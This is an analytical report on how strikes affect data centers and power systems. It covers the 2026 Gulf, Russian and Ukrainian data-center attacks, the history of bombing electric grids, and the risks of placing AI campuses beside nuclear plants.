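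The continued construction is weak evidence that the strikes failed to scare investors. Companies had signed many of these contracts before the war, and an abandoned, half-finished data center is worth little. The number of new projects in 2027 will be better evidence, but American chip policy will affect that number too. In July, four months after the strikes, the United States allowed G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to buy advanced AI chips without an export license. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that this permission ends on April 6, 2027, unless the two become American companies or Washington changes the rule. If investment drops next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to Iran.

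### How far this applies to training sites

The confirmed damage in the Gulf is to cloud data centers. AWS's list of disrupted services includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build their own. But none of the damaged sites is known to have held a large training cluster.

The strikes are good evidence that keeping copies within one region is not enough for a cloud provider in a war, and that copies in another country are worth having. They also show that a few drones can stop a region's normal service for months. If the internal damage report is right, Iran did this without destroying most of the servers.

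The owner of a gigawatt training campus would find it easier to save its data than AWS's customers did, but much harder to replace its chips. Careem could find room for its systems in another region overnight because it needed only a tiny share of Amazon's servers.

The strikes are weaker evidence of how much of a training campus a few drones would disable. Nineteen racks are about half a percent of the 3,557 in Foxconn's gigawatt design, and a training run could continue without them if the other halls still had power and cooling. In the UAE, though, the fire department cut power to the whole building. A campus with several buildings on separate power supplies might lose only one building, but no gigawatt site has yet gone through such an attack.

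The repair time is also a poor guide to how quickly an AI developer could recover. Most of Amazon's customers were already running their workloads elsewhere, so the company may have had little reason to rush repairs in a war zone. A developer that had lost its main training site would have much more reason to hurry, but it would also need far more chips.

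## What did Russia and Ukraine achieve by striking each other's data centers?

In September 2026, Russian strikes on data centers disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, but most of Ukraine's network kept working. Ukraine did more damage when it retaliated in October. Its drones hit three Yandex sites and interrupted payments, taxis, courts and cloud services across Russia. Yandex restored its main services by the end of the month, and the claim that the strikes set Russian AI back by years looks weak so far.

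### Russia's strikes

Russia had damaged telecommunications sites in Kyiv earlier, including an important data center on July 2, but the attacks became more systematic in September. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* reports that the September 23 strikes hit several data centers and internet providers. One provider lost an exchange where networks pass traffic to each other, which disrupted service in two other regions as well.

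Two strikes later that week had different results. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that on September 25 Russian forces damaged a data center belonging to Datagroup, which kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

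Russia's Defense Ministry said it was attacking military communications. It claimed that one site hit on September 23 carried internet traffic for Ukraine's Defense Ministry and that another served Ukrainian security agencies. The Kyiv Independent could not verify those claims. Russia's ministry also said that later strikes had cut off Ukrainian soldiers' internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that the data centers were civilian and that people depended on them for warnings of incoming missiles and drones. Both sides could be partly right, because a commercial provider can carry military and civilian traffic on the same equipment.

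The strikes continued on the night of December 2, when Russian drones hit a data center in Dnipro. The ministry said the Ukrainian military used it to process intelligence and satellite images. The Russian technology site CNews reported the claim but had no information about the damage.

Sources give different counts of the Ukrainian data centers Russia hit. Infobae (2026) cites a report in The Record that Russia had hit at least six before Ukraine struck back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* counts at least eight companies whose data centers Russia damaged or destroyed after September 23. Both counts may be correct, because several companies can rent space in one building.

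### Ukraine's reply

On October 8, Ukrainian drones started a fire at Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and the whole site stopped working. The data center was probably the target, because President Volodymyr Zelensky said the same day that Ukraine was answering strikes on its own data centers, and drones hit two more Yandex sites within three days. The target was unclear at first because, as The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports, the data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry.

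The October 9 strike disabled several modules of the Kaluga data center. The third strike, on October 11, completely shut down the Vladimir site. UA.NEWS's *Drones attacked Yandex's third data center in Russia* reports that two electrical substations also shut down, leaving about 5,000 residents without power. Drones targeted Vladimir again on October 16.

Ukraine also hit a Sberbank data center in Balakovo on October 14 and one serving the social network VKontakte (VK) in St. Petersburg on October 18. The number of Russian sites hit ranges from five to about seven, depending on who is counting:

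- An Associated Press article, Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), counts five: three for Yandex and one each for Sberbank and VK.
- The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) counts six of the 12 large data centers that those three companies own. It names only five regions, so it may be counting two at Vladimir, where Yandex was adding a second data center near the first.
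- TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) includes a site belonging to the Federal Tax Service.
- UA.NEWS's *Putin has required Russian data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity* mentions the tax service and also a data center in occupied Donetsk. Adding both to the Associated Press count gives seven.

### Why Russia lost so many services at once

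Yandex runs a search engine, maps, email, payments, taxis and food delivery, along with a cloud business that had more than 64,000 corporate customers in mid-2026. The failure of its data centers put all of these at risk at once. People could not check their balances or pay through Yandex Pay, and drivers and couriers could not withdraw their earnings. Taxi orders failed in Russia and several neighboring countries. Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Banks, supermarkets and a pizza chain had problems because they ran their systems on Yandex's cloud.

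According to Fortune, Yandex had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, but it lost all or part of three in four days. A source quoted in UA.NEWS's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* said the company could cope with losing one site, would have serious problems after losing two, and might lose its core services after three.

Yandex's cloud uses availability zones, as Amazon's does. By October 11, two zones were down and two were working, according to a status report relayed by 72news.ru. Most databases designed to survive a failure had switched to a working zone, though some could only read records, not save new ones. Yandex had been putting zones close together. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* announced a new zone near the existing Vladimir site, with a delay of less than a millisecond between the two. The short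 distance makes it easier to keep two copies of a database identical, but it also means one air raid can reach both sites.

Ukraine's network is more spread out than Russia's. Many smaller companies provide internet service, and companies and government bodies keep some of their data in other countries, whereas Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, told the Kyiv Independent that individual operators might go down for a couple of hours but that the internet would not disappear completely. He added that many providers can't afford enough backup equipment.

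Centralization probably explains much of the difference, as Zelensky has argued, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Ukraine concentrated its first three strikes on one company's largest sites, while Russia attacked many smaller targets. The number of drones each side used is also unknown. Russia might have lost much less if Ukraine had spread the same strikes over a dozen unrelated companies.

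Ukraine showed that it could retaliate by striking Russian data centers. It's less clear whether this made Russia more cautious. CNews's list of earlier Russian strikes includes none between early October and the attack on Dnipro, but the list may be incomplete, and Russia was still willing to hit a data center in December.

### What Yandex restored

Yandex recovered mainly by moving work elsewhere. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that the company had quickly moved its key systems to reserve sites it had already prepared and that his ministry had helped it find more space, ServerNews reports. Three rival cloud companies, including VK Cloud, agreed to take in Yandex's customers. VK Cloud's parent company lost a data center to drones nine days later.

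Taxis, food delivery and scooter rental were back on October 19, and Yandex Pay had recovered its main functions by the end of the month, according to Expert's *«Яндекс» заявил о невозможности восстановить часть данных в Yandex Cloud*. On November 10, the company announced that cloud customers could again access 97.16% of their data. Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud* reports that the other 2.84% can't be recovered, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Yandex said customers who had used its backup tools lost no data. It hasn't disclosed how many customers did lose data.

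The company now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines (the rented servers that cloud customers use). It has also opened a zone at an undisclosed location. In June it had planned campuses of up to 180 MW, with several data centers sharing the same outside infrastructure, but in its October financial report it said it was moving to a more distributed model.

The financial damage is still uncertain. The research firm ComNews estimated that a full day's outage would cost Yandex about 4 billion rubles, close to its entire daily revenue of about 4.5 billion, but the disruption on most days was much smaller. Yandex withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for 2026, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры* (2026). But it said it didn't plan to raise capital spending, because it had already invested in reserve capacity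 and equipment.

### How long repairs may take

iXBT.com, relaying an article in Kommersant, gives these estimates for repairs:

- two to six months to replace power, cooling and other engineering equipment;
- about a year and a half to put up a new data center building;
- as long as two years to replace supercomputers, because of sanctions.

The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) also reports that industry participants thought it nearly impossible to buy a large number of servers before the end of 2026. Most experts in the Associated Press article expected repairs to take months, if not years. All of these are forecasts from October, mostly by people outside Yandex who had not inspected the damage. The estimate for buildings is close to the minimum of 18 months it takes to build a new data center in peacetime, so it leaves little room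 for delays or another attack.

### The shortage of spare capacity

Russia was short of data center space before the strikes. Kommersant estimated that Yandex lost about 115 MW, while companies were already looking for 150 to 200 MW they could not find. Moscow had only about 50 MW unused in November. Some companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

On November 2, President Vladimir Putin ordered owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for government information systems. TechRadar's *Russian data centers ordered to save 10% of capacity for state use* (2026) reports that owners had ten days to comply. They can keep using the reserved capacity until a government commission asks for it, and then they have 24 hours to hand it over. The state pays for the capacity but sets a maximum price.

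The order does not add capacity. Market participants told Kommersant that customers were already using nearly 90% of Russia's cloud resources, so a 10% reserve roughly equals the unused capacity. If the state calls on the reserve during another outage, some operators will presumably have to move or switch off paying customers within a day. This would protect government services but disrupt private ones. The reserve also wouldn't help much if drones hit the site that holds it.

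### Did the strikes set Russian AI back by years?

Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race. The argument depends largely on three Yandex supercomputers that were at Sasovo or Vladimir. Yandex uses them to train its language models, among other things.

| Supercomputer | Site | Speed in the Linpack test (petaflops) | Nvidia A100 chips | World rank, Nov. 2021 | World rank, June 2026 |
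|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 21.53 | 1,592 | 19 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 16.02 | 1,088 | 36 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 12.81 | about 1,050 (estimate) | 40 | 161 |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The speeds and ranks come from CNews, and the chip counts from Yandex's *Supercomputers* and volny.centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. The estimate for Lyapunov assumes about the same ratio of chips to theoretical peak speed as in the other two.

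A source told Kommersant that these machines made up 73% of Russia's supercomputing power, though this presumably counts only machines that appear in public rankings. They are small by world standards. Together they have about 3,700 A100s, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s, since an H100 does roughly three times as much AI arithmetic per second. The world's largest AI site had some 600 times that computing power in May.

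The most detailed case that Russian data centers were badly damaged comes from an investigation by T-invariant, an online outlet that covers Russian science. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarizes it. Yandex cools its halls with outside air, and according to the investigation, the fans drew in soot and other products of the fires, which settled in the racks and caused widespread short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and replacing damaged A100 GPUs could take years.

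The mechanism is plausible, because Yandex advertised in June that its data centers use outside air without additional chilling. But on October 26 Yandex said that none of the three supercomputers was damaged and that it had already moved them to new sites, Kommersant reports. The company has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, and it gave no date for restarting the machines. Soot may also have ruined other servers, or caused damage that will only show up later.

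If Yandex is telling the truth, it lost some weeks or months of work on the supercomputers because of the strikes. If it isn't, sanctions would make the loss much harder to repair. The United States restricts exports of the A100 and newer chips to Russia, so Yandex cannot legally buy the same machines again. LB.ua reports that buying advanced chips through third countries takes longer and costs several times as much. If Yandex does have to replace the supercomputers, the estimate of two years seems reasonable.

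The supercomputers are also only part of Yandex's AI capacity. Yandex lists Chervonenkis's power as 583, presumably in kilowatts, and at that rate the three would use about 1.4 MW, a little over 1% of the 115 MW the company lost. A Yandex executive told Forbes in September that servers that answer users' requests during the day train models at night. A former head of Yandex in Ukraine estimated that the company had lost at least half its computing power, according to volny.centrum.cz. If that is right, Yandex may have to choose between training new models and serving its users, even though its supercomputers survived.

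Russia also had less to lose in AI than the claim suggests. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) had already described the country as falling behind in supercomputers and language models. In July 2026, more than two months before the strikes, Kiselev wrote in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that concentrating political power in a small circle leads to technological stagnation. The strikes have probably delayed Yandex's AI work by months, possibly longer. Showing that they delayed Russian AI as a whole by years would take much more evidence, such as proof that the supercomputers never restarted.

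### The dispute over bots

Zelensky also said that the strikes had reduced the activity of Russian accounts that spread political propaganda abroad. The BBC asked researchers who track such accounts, and they found no evidence of this. One group, dTeam, had seen no change in traffic from the accounts it knew to be Russian. Infobae reports that Zelensky's office then said he had meant the general mood on social media, not a measured drop.

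Analysts at the Ukrainian group CAT-UA did record less activity from networks of bots that spread messages against mobilization and against Zelensky. The drop could be a real effect on a different set of accounts or an ordinary fluctuation. The internet company Cloudflare saw a sharp fall in traffic from Yandex's networks, including from YandexBot, which collects web pages for Yandex's search engine and has nothing to do with propaganda. According to volny.centrum.cz, some of the malicious automated traffic soon moved to other hosting companies. Bots need little computing power and can run almost anywhere, so destroying a data center is a poor way to stop them for long.

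### From 63 megawatts to a gigawatt

The drones disabled only part of the 63 MW site at Kaluga. Even the 115 MW that Yandex lost across three sites is about a ninth of the capacity of a gigawatt campus. If a similar attack disabled 115 MW at such a campus, the owner could in principle keep running the other 885 MW, provided the remaining buildings still had power and cooling. But an attacker could threaten the whole campus by reaching one location, whereas Ukraine had to reach three.

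Soot may be less of a problem at a modern AI site, because liquid-cooled racks need much less outside air. Yandex had only begun to add liquid cooling in June. Smoke from a fire inside the building would still be dangerous.

Yandex's recovery is the part of this case least applicable to a gigawatt AI campus. Its three supercomputers worked independently of each other, and modern racks could hold the same number of chips in about 50 cabinets. Yandex could move the machines by truck and needed only about 1.4 MW to run them at the new site. To move a gigawatt campus, the owner would have to find about 20 times as much power as all the unused data center capacity in Moscow.

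## What has the bombing of electric power systems achieved?

Air forces have several times cut off most of a country's electricity. This has rarely stopped an army from fighting or forced a government to give in, though Serbia in 1999 may be an exception. An AI data center is easier to stop by cutting off its electricity than an army is, because the data center uses far more power.

### Germany and Japan

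American air planners chose electricity as a target before the United States entered the Second World War. Their August 1941 plan called for destroying 50 German power plants, which they thought would remove about 40% of the country's generating capacity, slow weapons production and lower morale. The Allies never attacked the German grid systematically, however. According to *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994), electricity was thirteenth on a list of proposed targets by March 1943, because analysts believed that Germany could easily move power between regions and commanders preferred targets that would weaken the German army before an invasion.

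The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) suggests that this was a mistake. The Survey, a commission that studied the results of the bombing, found that Germany had little spare capacity and couldn't move much power between regions. It concluded that attacks on power plants and substations would have seriously affected war production. Hansell, one of the officers who wrote the 1941 plan, adds that such attacks would also have been catastrophic for German civilians.

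Griffith, a US Air Force major, is less sure. In November 1943 a power shortage equal to 8% of peak demand reduced German steel production by 20%, but he found no evidence that the lost production mattered, because factories could draw on stocks. Industrial firms owned 42% of Germany's generating capacity, so destroying half of the public supply would have removed only about 29% of the total. Most factories worked a single shift, so they could have spread their demand over the day.

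Nobody can settle this argument, because the campaign never took place. There is less disagreement about Japan, which got most of its power from many small hydroelectric plants. The Survey thought the planners were right not to bomb them.

### North Korea and North Vietnam

In June 1952, after almost a year of peace talks in Korea, American commanders attacked North Korea's hydroelectric plants to put pressure on its government and its allies. In four days, their aircraft destroyed 11 of 13 generating facilities and about 90% of the country's power supply. North Korea was blacked out for two weeks. Northeast China, which imported power from one of the dams, lost 23% of the electricity it needed that year, and 30 of 51 important industries there missed their production targets.

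Soviet and Chinese technicians started repairs immediately, while North Korean factories staggered their shifts and bought small generators. The army kept fighting because most of its supplies came from abroad. The war continued for more than a year.

The United States tried again in North Vietnam, where it wanted the government to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. By the end of May 1967, American bombing had destroyed 85% of the North's generating capacity. About 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations supplied the most important users, and Soviet and Chinese aid made up for lost industrial production. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that the lights had not stayed off in the port of Haiphong and that the war effort didn't depend on them anyway.

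Further bombing in 1972 eliminated almost 90% of North Vietnam's generating capacity. One plant in Hanoi was out of action for six months. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973, weeks after the last raids. But only 12% of the bombing sorties in those raids were against power targets, and Griffith considers the influence of the attacks on power on the agreement unclear.

North Vietnam also had very little electricity to lose. Its working capacity before the December 1972 raids was 115 MW, about a ninth of what a one-gigawatt data center campus uses. Small generators could replace much of that, but they would be a poor replacement for a modern industrial country's supply.

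### Iraq

In 1991 the American-led coalition attacked Iraq's power system to paralyze its leaders and armed forces. Iraq had 9,500 MW of capacity, nearly twice its peak demand. American aircraft flew 215 sorties against the system, about 1% of their total, and left less than 300 MW working.

The historian Richard Davis, in an extract published by the Danish Peace Academy, writes that the blackout forced Iraq's air defenses onto backup generators and hampered daily government work. Griffith saw its effects firsthand after Iraqi forces shot down his aircraft on January 19 and held him for 42 days, partly in Baghdad. Most of the places where he was held had no electricity, but the underground military intelligence headquarters had lights, heating and a working kitchen. A prison run by the intelligence service had its own generator and a working elevator.

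These accounts are compatible. An army that suddenly has to switch to generators may lose some radar coverage or communications for a while, which can matter a lot on the first night of an air war, but it can keep its most important buildings running for weeks. Iraq restored its electricity supply by the summer of 1991 despite sanctions, according to an Air Force survey that Griffith cites.

### Serbia

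NATO's aims in 1999 were limited. Brookings (2016) explains that the alliance wanted Yugoslav president Slobodan Milosevic to accept an international force in Kosovo and autonomy for its ethnic Albanian majority. NATO did not demand independence for Kosovo or a new government in Belgrade.

In early May, NATO used carbon-filament munitions, similar to weapons the United States had reportedly used in Iraq. These munitions release clouds of fine conductive threads that cause short circuits, and protective switches then cut off the power, usually without much lasting damage. About 70% of Serbia lost electricity, but crews restored most of it within about a day. NATO repeated the attack a few days later with similar results. In late May it returned to explosive weapons, whose damage takes much longer to repair.

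Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on June 3. Hosmer (2001), in *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, argues that the bombing of infrastructure made the Serbian public and officials in Belgrade more interested in ending the war. Milosevic also believed that if he refused the terms, much more destructive bombing would follow and threaten his hold on power. RAND's summary of the book calls the cumulative effect of air power the most decisive factor, but also mentions Russia's decision to endorse NATO's terms.

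The blackouts probably added to the pressure on Milosevic, and the timing fits the theory that they helped. But there's no good way to tell whether he would have held out without them, because NATO was bombing bridges, factories and government buildings in the same weeks. Hosmer's argument is about infrastructure as a whole. Milosevic was also losing diplomatic support, and NATO was asking him for less than total surrender.

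### Ukraine

Russia began its large-scale attacks on Ukraine's grid in October 2022. In January 2023, Responsible Statecraft (2023) argued that the strikes had backfired by making Western governments more willing to send advanced weapons. The attacks continued, and in June 2024 Zelensky said that Russia had destroyed 9 GW of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand.

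The attacks grew heavier in the autumn of 2025. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *As of Dec, energy companies restore half of 8 GW of generation*, Russia damaged 8 GW of capacity in three months and disabled an average of 60 transformers a month. Acting energy minister Artem Nekrasov said that crews had restored about half of that capacity by December and would need two months to restore the system if the attacks stopped. New large transformers take years to arrive, so he was presumably counting on repairs, spare equipment and rerouting power.

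Fakty's *РФ повредила 8,5 ГВт генерации* (2026) reports that Russia repeatedly hit plants that Ukraine had just repaired, and that stocks of spare equipment were almost gone by January 20. Damage to power lines also forced nuclear plants to reduce their output, according to Verkkouutiset's *Ydinvoimalat vähentävät tuotantoaan pommitusten takia Ukrainassa*.

UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* summarizes a study by the research project Green Deal Ukraine. At the worst point of the winter of 2025–26, Ukraine had 10.5 to 12 GW of conventional generation available for a peak demand of about 18 GW. The grid as a whole kept working. Imports covered up to 1.9 GW of the shortfall, and planned and emergency power cuts removed much of the rest.

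In October 2026, Zelensky said Russia had attacked electricity, oil and gas facilities 76 times in the week after President Trump announced an "energy truce". Mediafax's *Ucraina se grăbește să-și asigure aprovizionarea cu energie înainte de venirea iernii* reports that one night of strikes left at least 550,000 households without power. Kyiv's mayor said the city's own generating capacity was destroyed despite repairs since the previous winter. The city's three large plants can produce about 1.3 GW when operational.

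Outages were continuing in early December. UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* reports emergency cuts in Kyiv on December 2. It also says that the energy company DTEK reconnected nearly 8 million households in November, a total that presumably counts many homes more than once. The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group expects shortages from November to March in all three of its scenarios:

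- In mild weather with no major new damage, the shortage reaches 2.57 GW at its worst and lasts for about 290 hours in total, or 8% of the time.
- With heavier attacks, it reaches 5.67 GW and lasts for about 2,464 hours, or 68% of the time.
- With new damage and several days at −20°C, it reaches 6.67 GW.

Four years of attacks have done great damage to Ukraine's economy but have not made the country surrender. They may still have reduced its weapons production or diverted air defenses from the front, but the figures for lost electricity generation don't measure either effect.

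### Why experts disagree

John Warden, a US Air Force colonel who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, made the best-known case for attacking electricity. In *The Enemy as a System* (1995), he describes a state as five rings, with its leaders at the center. Around them are essentials such as electricity and fuel, then transport, the population and finally the armed forces. Warden argues that an attacker can now paralyze a state without first defeating its army, by hitting many vital targets almost at once, before the enemy can repair or protect them.

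Iraq lost its electricity quickly, as the theory predicts, but the coalition also bombed the Iraqi army for weeks and then beat it on the ground. War on the Rocks criticizes Warden's influence for another reason, arguing that the hope of a single decisive blow led the Air Force to neglect long campaigns against enemy supply lines, which have a better record.

Griffith uses the history of American bombing up to 1991 to assess four reasons for attacking a power system: to lower civilian morale, to put pressure on leaders, to disrupt military operations and to slow war production. He accepts only the last, and only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons and can't import replacements. His case against the other three is persuasive for Korea and Vietnam, but he had few examples, and both countries had powerful allies.

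Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, studied more than thirty air campaigns. He argues that bombing can force a government to back down by defeating its military strategy, an approach he calls denial, but not by hurting its economy, people or leaders. Mace, in an article also called *Bombing to Win*, quotes Pape's conclusion that "No strategic bombing campaign has ever yielded decisive results."

Pape's critics find his categories too mechanical, according to War on the Rocks. Electricity illustrates the problem, because the same blackout can stop an arms factory, which looks like denial, and leave families without heat, which is punishment. Whether a campaign counts as denial or punishment depends partly on what the attacker meant to achieve.

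Hosmer's account of Serbia is the hardest to reconcile with Pape's conclusion, but both could be right if Milosevic was an unusual case, because Pape compares many wars and Hosmer explains one leader's decision. Bombing the economy might usually fail but occasionally work against an isolated leader who can end the war without giving up power.

### Harm to civilians

When the grid fails, soldiers can often get a generator and fuel, but most households can't, and they may lose water, sewage service and heating as well as lighting.

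In Iraq, hospitals lost power, water purification broke down and sewage contaminated the water supply. One report attributed 70,000 deaths to the loss of electricity. Griffith thinks this is much too high, partly because it would mean a death rate almost 20 times that from dysentery and typhoid in Japan in 1944. By his own figures the ratio is closer to 11. The comparison is also weak, because the Allies never systematically attacked Japan's power system and most of its water supply kept working. The number of deaths is uncertain, but Griffith agrees that the effects on Iraqi civilians were severe.

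Attacks on Ukraine's power plants can also cut off heating in winter. Kyiv's three large plants supply the city with both heat and electricity, so damage to one can leave homes without either. After two attacks in January 2026, thousands of buildings in and around the city had no heating. Later that month the European Commission sent 447 generators to Ukraine, mainly for hospitals, shelters and other essential services. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that more than a million people were then living in freezing temperatures without electricity, heating or water. Maxim Timchenko, the head of the energy company DTEK, warned that the country was close to a humanitarian catastrophe.

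An attacker who bombed the public grid to shut down a data center would also cause this kind of harm. The data center might be one of the last customers to lose power, because it has its own backup supply.

### Why an AI data center is different from an army

Griffith gives three reasons why armies keep working in a blackout: they need little power from the grid, they have priority for whatever is left, and they own generators. A gigawatt data center campus may also have priority and its own generators, but it needs a huge amount of electricity.

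Around 1990, the US Department of Defense used a little over 1% of the country's electricity. Griffith's figures work out to an average of about 4 GW, as much as four 1 GW data center campuses would use. The largest military generators he mentions produce 1.5 MW each. A 1 GW campus would need almost 670 of them running at full power, and its owner would have to keep them all supplied with fuel.

In this respect a data center is more like a German steelworks than an army, and Griffith's one exception, war production, is the part of his study that applies best. An attacker can delay an AI project simply by keeping its chips off, without frightening the public or changing a leader's mind.

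Steelworks could also draw on their stocks during a power cut, but computing cannot be stored. Running trained models at sites abroad would reduce the loss, much as imports did for North Korea and North Vietnam, but a halted training run would fall behind schedule.

A campus with its own gas plant might keep running through a national blackout, as many German factories could have done. But an attacker who wants to stop one campus can strike its power plant without blacking out the country.

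It's less clear whether a campus would get priority for rationed power. North Vietnam probably reserved its remaining supply for important factories, embassies and government buildings. Japan restricted decorative lighting and elevators during the Second World War and set monthly quotas for less important businesses. In January 2026 Ukraine's economy minister, Oleksii Sobolev, said the government was trying to send as much electricity as possible to households, while generators with a total capacity of more than 1 GW helped businesses keep working.

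A government would probably protect a data center that ran air defense software or hospital records. It would have less reason to protect one that was training a new commercial model, unless it thought the model could help win the war. Many campuses do several kinds of work, so officials might supply power to some halls and switch off others.

The size of a country's power system matters too. At the worst point last winter, a one-gigawatt campus in Ukraine would have needed 8% to 10% of the available conventional generation, which few governments could justify while people were freezing. In the United States, a gigawatt is about 0.2% of average national demand, so the government could spare it much more easily, provided that the lines to the campus still worked.

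DiXi's forecast gives an idea of how rationing could affect a gigawatt campus if the government cut off its grid power during every hour of shortage this winter. In the mildest scenario, the campus would lose grid power for 290 hours. The owner could keep everything running on diesel, but that would take more than 70 million liters, or about 2,400 tanker loads, so it might be better to pause training. With heavier attacks, the campus would be without grid power for more than two-thirds of the winter. It would then need about 616 million liters of diesel, which a government short of fuel is unlikely to provide for AI training.

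Short, frequent power cuts would stop work for longer than the cuts themselves last, because a large site can take hours to restart each time. A developer would lose less time if the grid operator made the cuts on a fixed schedule that let the site run for several days at a time, but emergency cuts after an air raid are unscheduled.

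## What changes when a data center stands beside a nuclear plant?

A neighboring nuclear plant probably endangers a data center more than it protects it. The reactor may deter a careful attacker, but a strike on the data center could also damage the equipment that keeps the reactor cool. Since 2022, wars have repeatedly cut nuclear plants off from the grid without breaching a reactor.

### Three ways to buy nuclear power

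AI companies want nuclear power because reactors run day and night in any weather without emitting carbon dioxide. Constellation (2026), the largest American nuclear operator, reported that the plants it runs produced 97.2% of their maximum output from July to September. Summer figures are usually high because operators do most of their refueling in spring and autumn. A reactor also runs for 18 to 24 months on one load of fuel, whereas a gas plant needs a constant supply from its pipeline.

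Under the most common arrangement, a contract for grid power, the nuclear plant feeds the public grid and the data centers draw from it, possibly hundreds of kilometers away. In September 2026 Amazon agreed to buy 690 MW from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, but all of the plant's electricity will flow to the regional grid, according to FOX 5 DC's *Amazon, Constellation back expansion of Maryland’s only nuclear plant*. In October Google signed a contract to pay for about 890 MW of extra capacity at 11 existing reactors. Krishnan (2026), in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*, notes that such upgrades avoid the long delays of building new reactors.

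Two other grid contracts cover the output of a whole plant:

- **Crane**, in Pennsylvania, is the Three Mile Island reactor that did not melt down in 1979. It closed in 2019. Microsoft will buy its 835 MW for data centers in several states, The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival* reports. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) gives 2027 as the restart date. In July, the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected the remaining approvals around May 2027, according to WPSU's *Three Mile Island reactor restart progresses through environmental review, public comments* (2026).
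- **Clinton**, in Illinois, is already running. Meta agreed in 2025 to buy its output of about 1.1 GW for 20 years from June 2027.

A direct connection carries power from the plant to the data center without using the public grid. The best-known example is the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, where Amazon has a neighboring campus and an arrangement for 300 MW. In November 2024 federal regulators rejected a plan to enlarge that arrangement. The plant's main owner, Talen Energy, then signed a contract for up to 1,920 MW of grid power, and Utility Dive reports that the original 300 MW was to move to grid supply in spring 2026, after transmission upgrades. In Talen Energy's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives said sales to Amazon were growing. It is unclear whether the move to grid supply has happened.

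The most ambitious option is to build new reactors. Amazon, the reactor developer X-energy and the utility American Electric Power want to build 12 small reactors, totaling 960 MW, at a former coal plant in Indiana to supply both Amazon and the regional grid. *Amazon Funds Nuclear Project Planned to Generate Nearly 1 Gigawatt* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the companies are still evaluating the project and have not confirmed a start date. The project and a similar one in Washington State are part of a plan for more than 5 GW by 2039.

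China has no well-documented project that ties a gigawatt AI campus to a particular reactor. Its nuclear plants are nearly all on the coast and mostly feed the public grid.

When the reactor stops, a campus with only a direct connection loses its supply, while a grid customer can draw on other plants. The danger from a strike, however, depends on how close the buildings are to the reactors, and Amazon's roughly 1,200 acres at Susquehanna will stay next to them however the electricity is delivered. In *Salem Township (and Especially Its Landowners) Welcome More Data Center and Energy*, a post that strongly favors the development, Willis counts four existing or planned campuses in the township, one of them designed for 4 GW. Another may not use nuclear power at all, since it would get about 2 GW from two new gas plants, according to NCPA's *PPL outlines plans for new power plants to serve Salem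 Township*.

### Why a reactor that is off still needs power

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel stays hot because radioactive atoms in it continue to decay. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a share of the heat the reactor produced at full power, is

0.062 × [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²],

where *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor ran before that. A reactor that generates 1 GW of electricity produces about 3 GW of heat. If it has run for a year, the formula gives about 180 MW one second after shutdown, 30 MW after an hour, 13 MW after a day and 4 MW after a month. Even 13 MW can boil away about 450 metric tons of water a day.

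Most large reactors need electric pumps to remove this heat, and a plant that has shut down can't generate the power for them. It normally takes that power from the grid. If the lines or transformers fail, things happen in this order:

1. Emergency diesel generators start and run the pumps.
2. If the generators fail or run out of fuel, batteries power instruments and some controls, typically for a few hours.
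3. If nobody restores cooling, the water around the fuel boils off. The fuel can then melt and release radioactive material.

In 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power lines to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami disabled most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down even though they had shut down automatically.

Spent fuel also needs cooling, so it sits in pools of water for years after it leaves the reactor. At many plants, these pools are outside the thick containment building. Older fuel gives off much less heat, so staff usually have days or weeks before a pool boils dry, though a leak would shorten that time.

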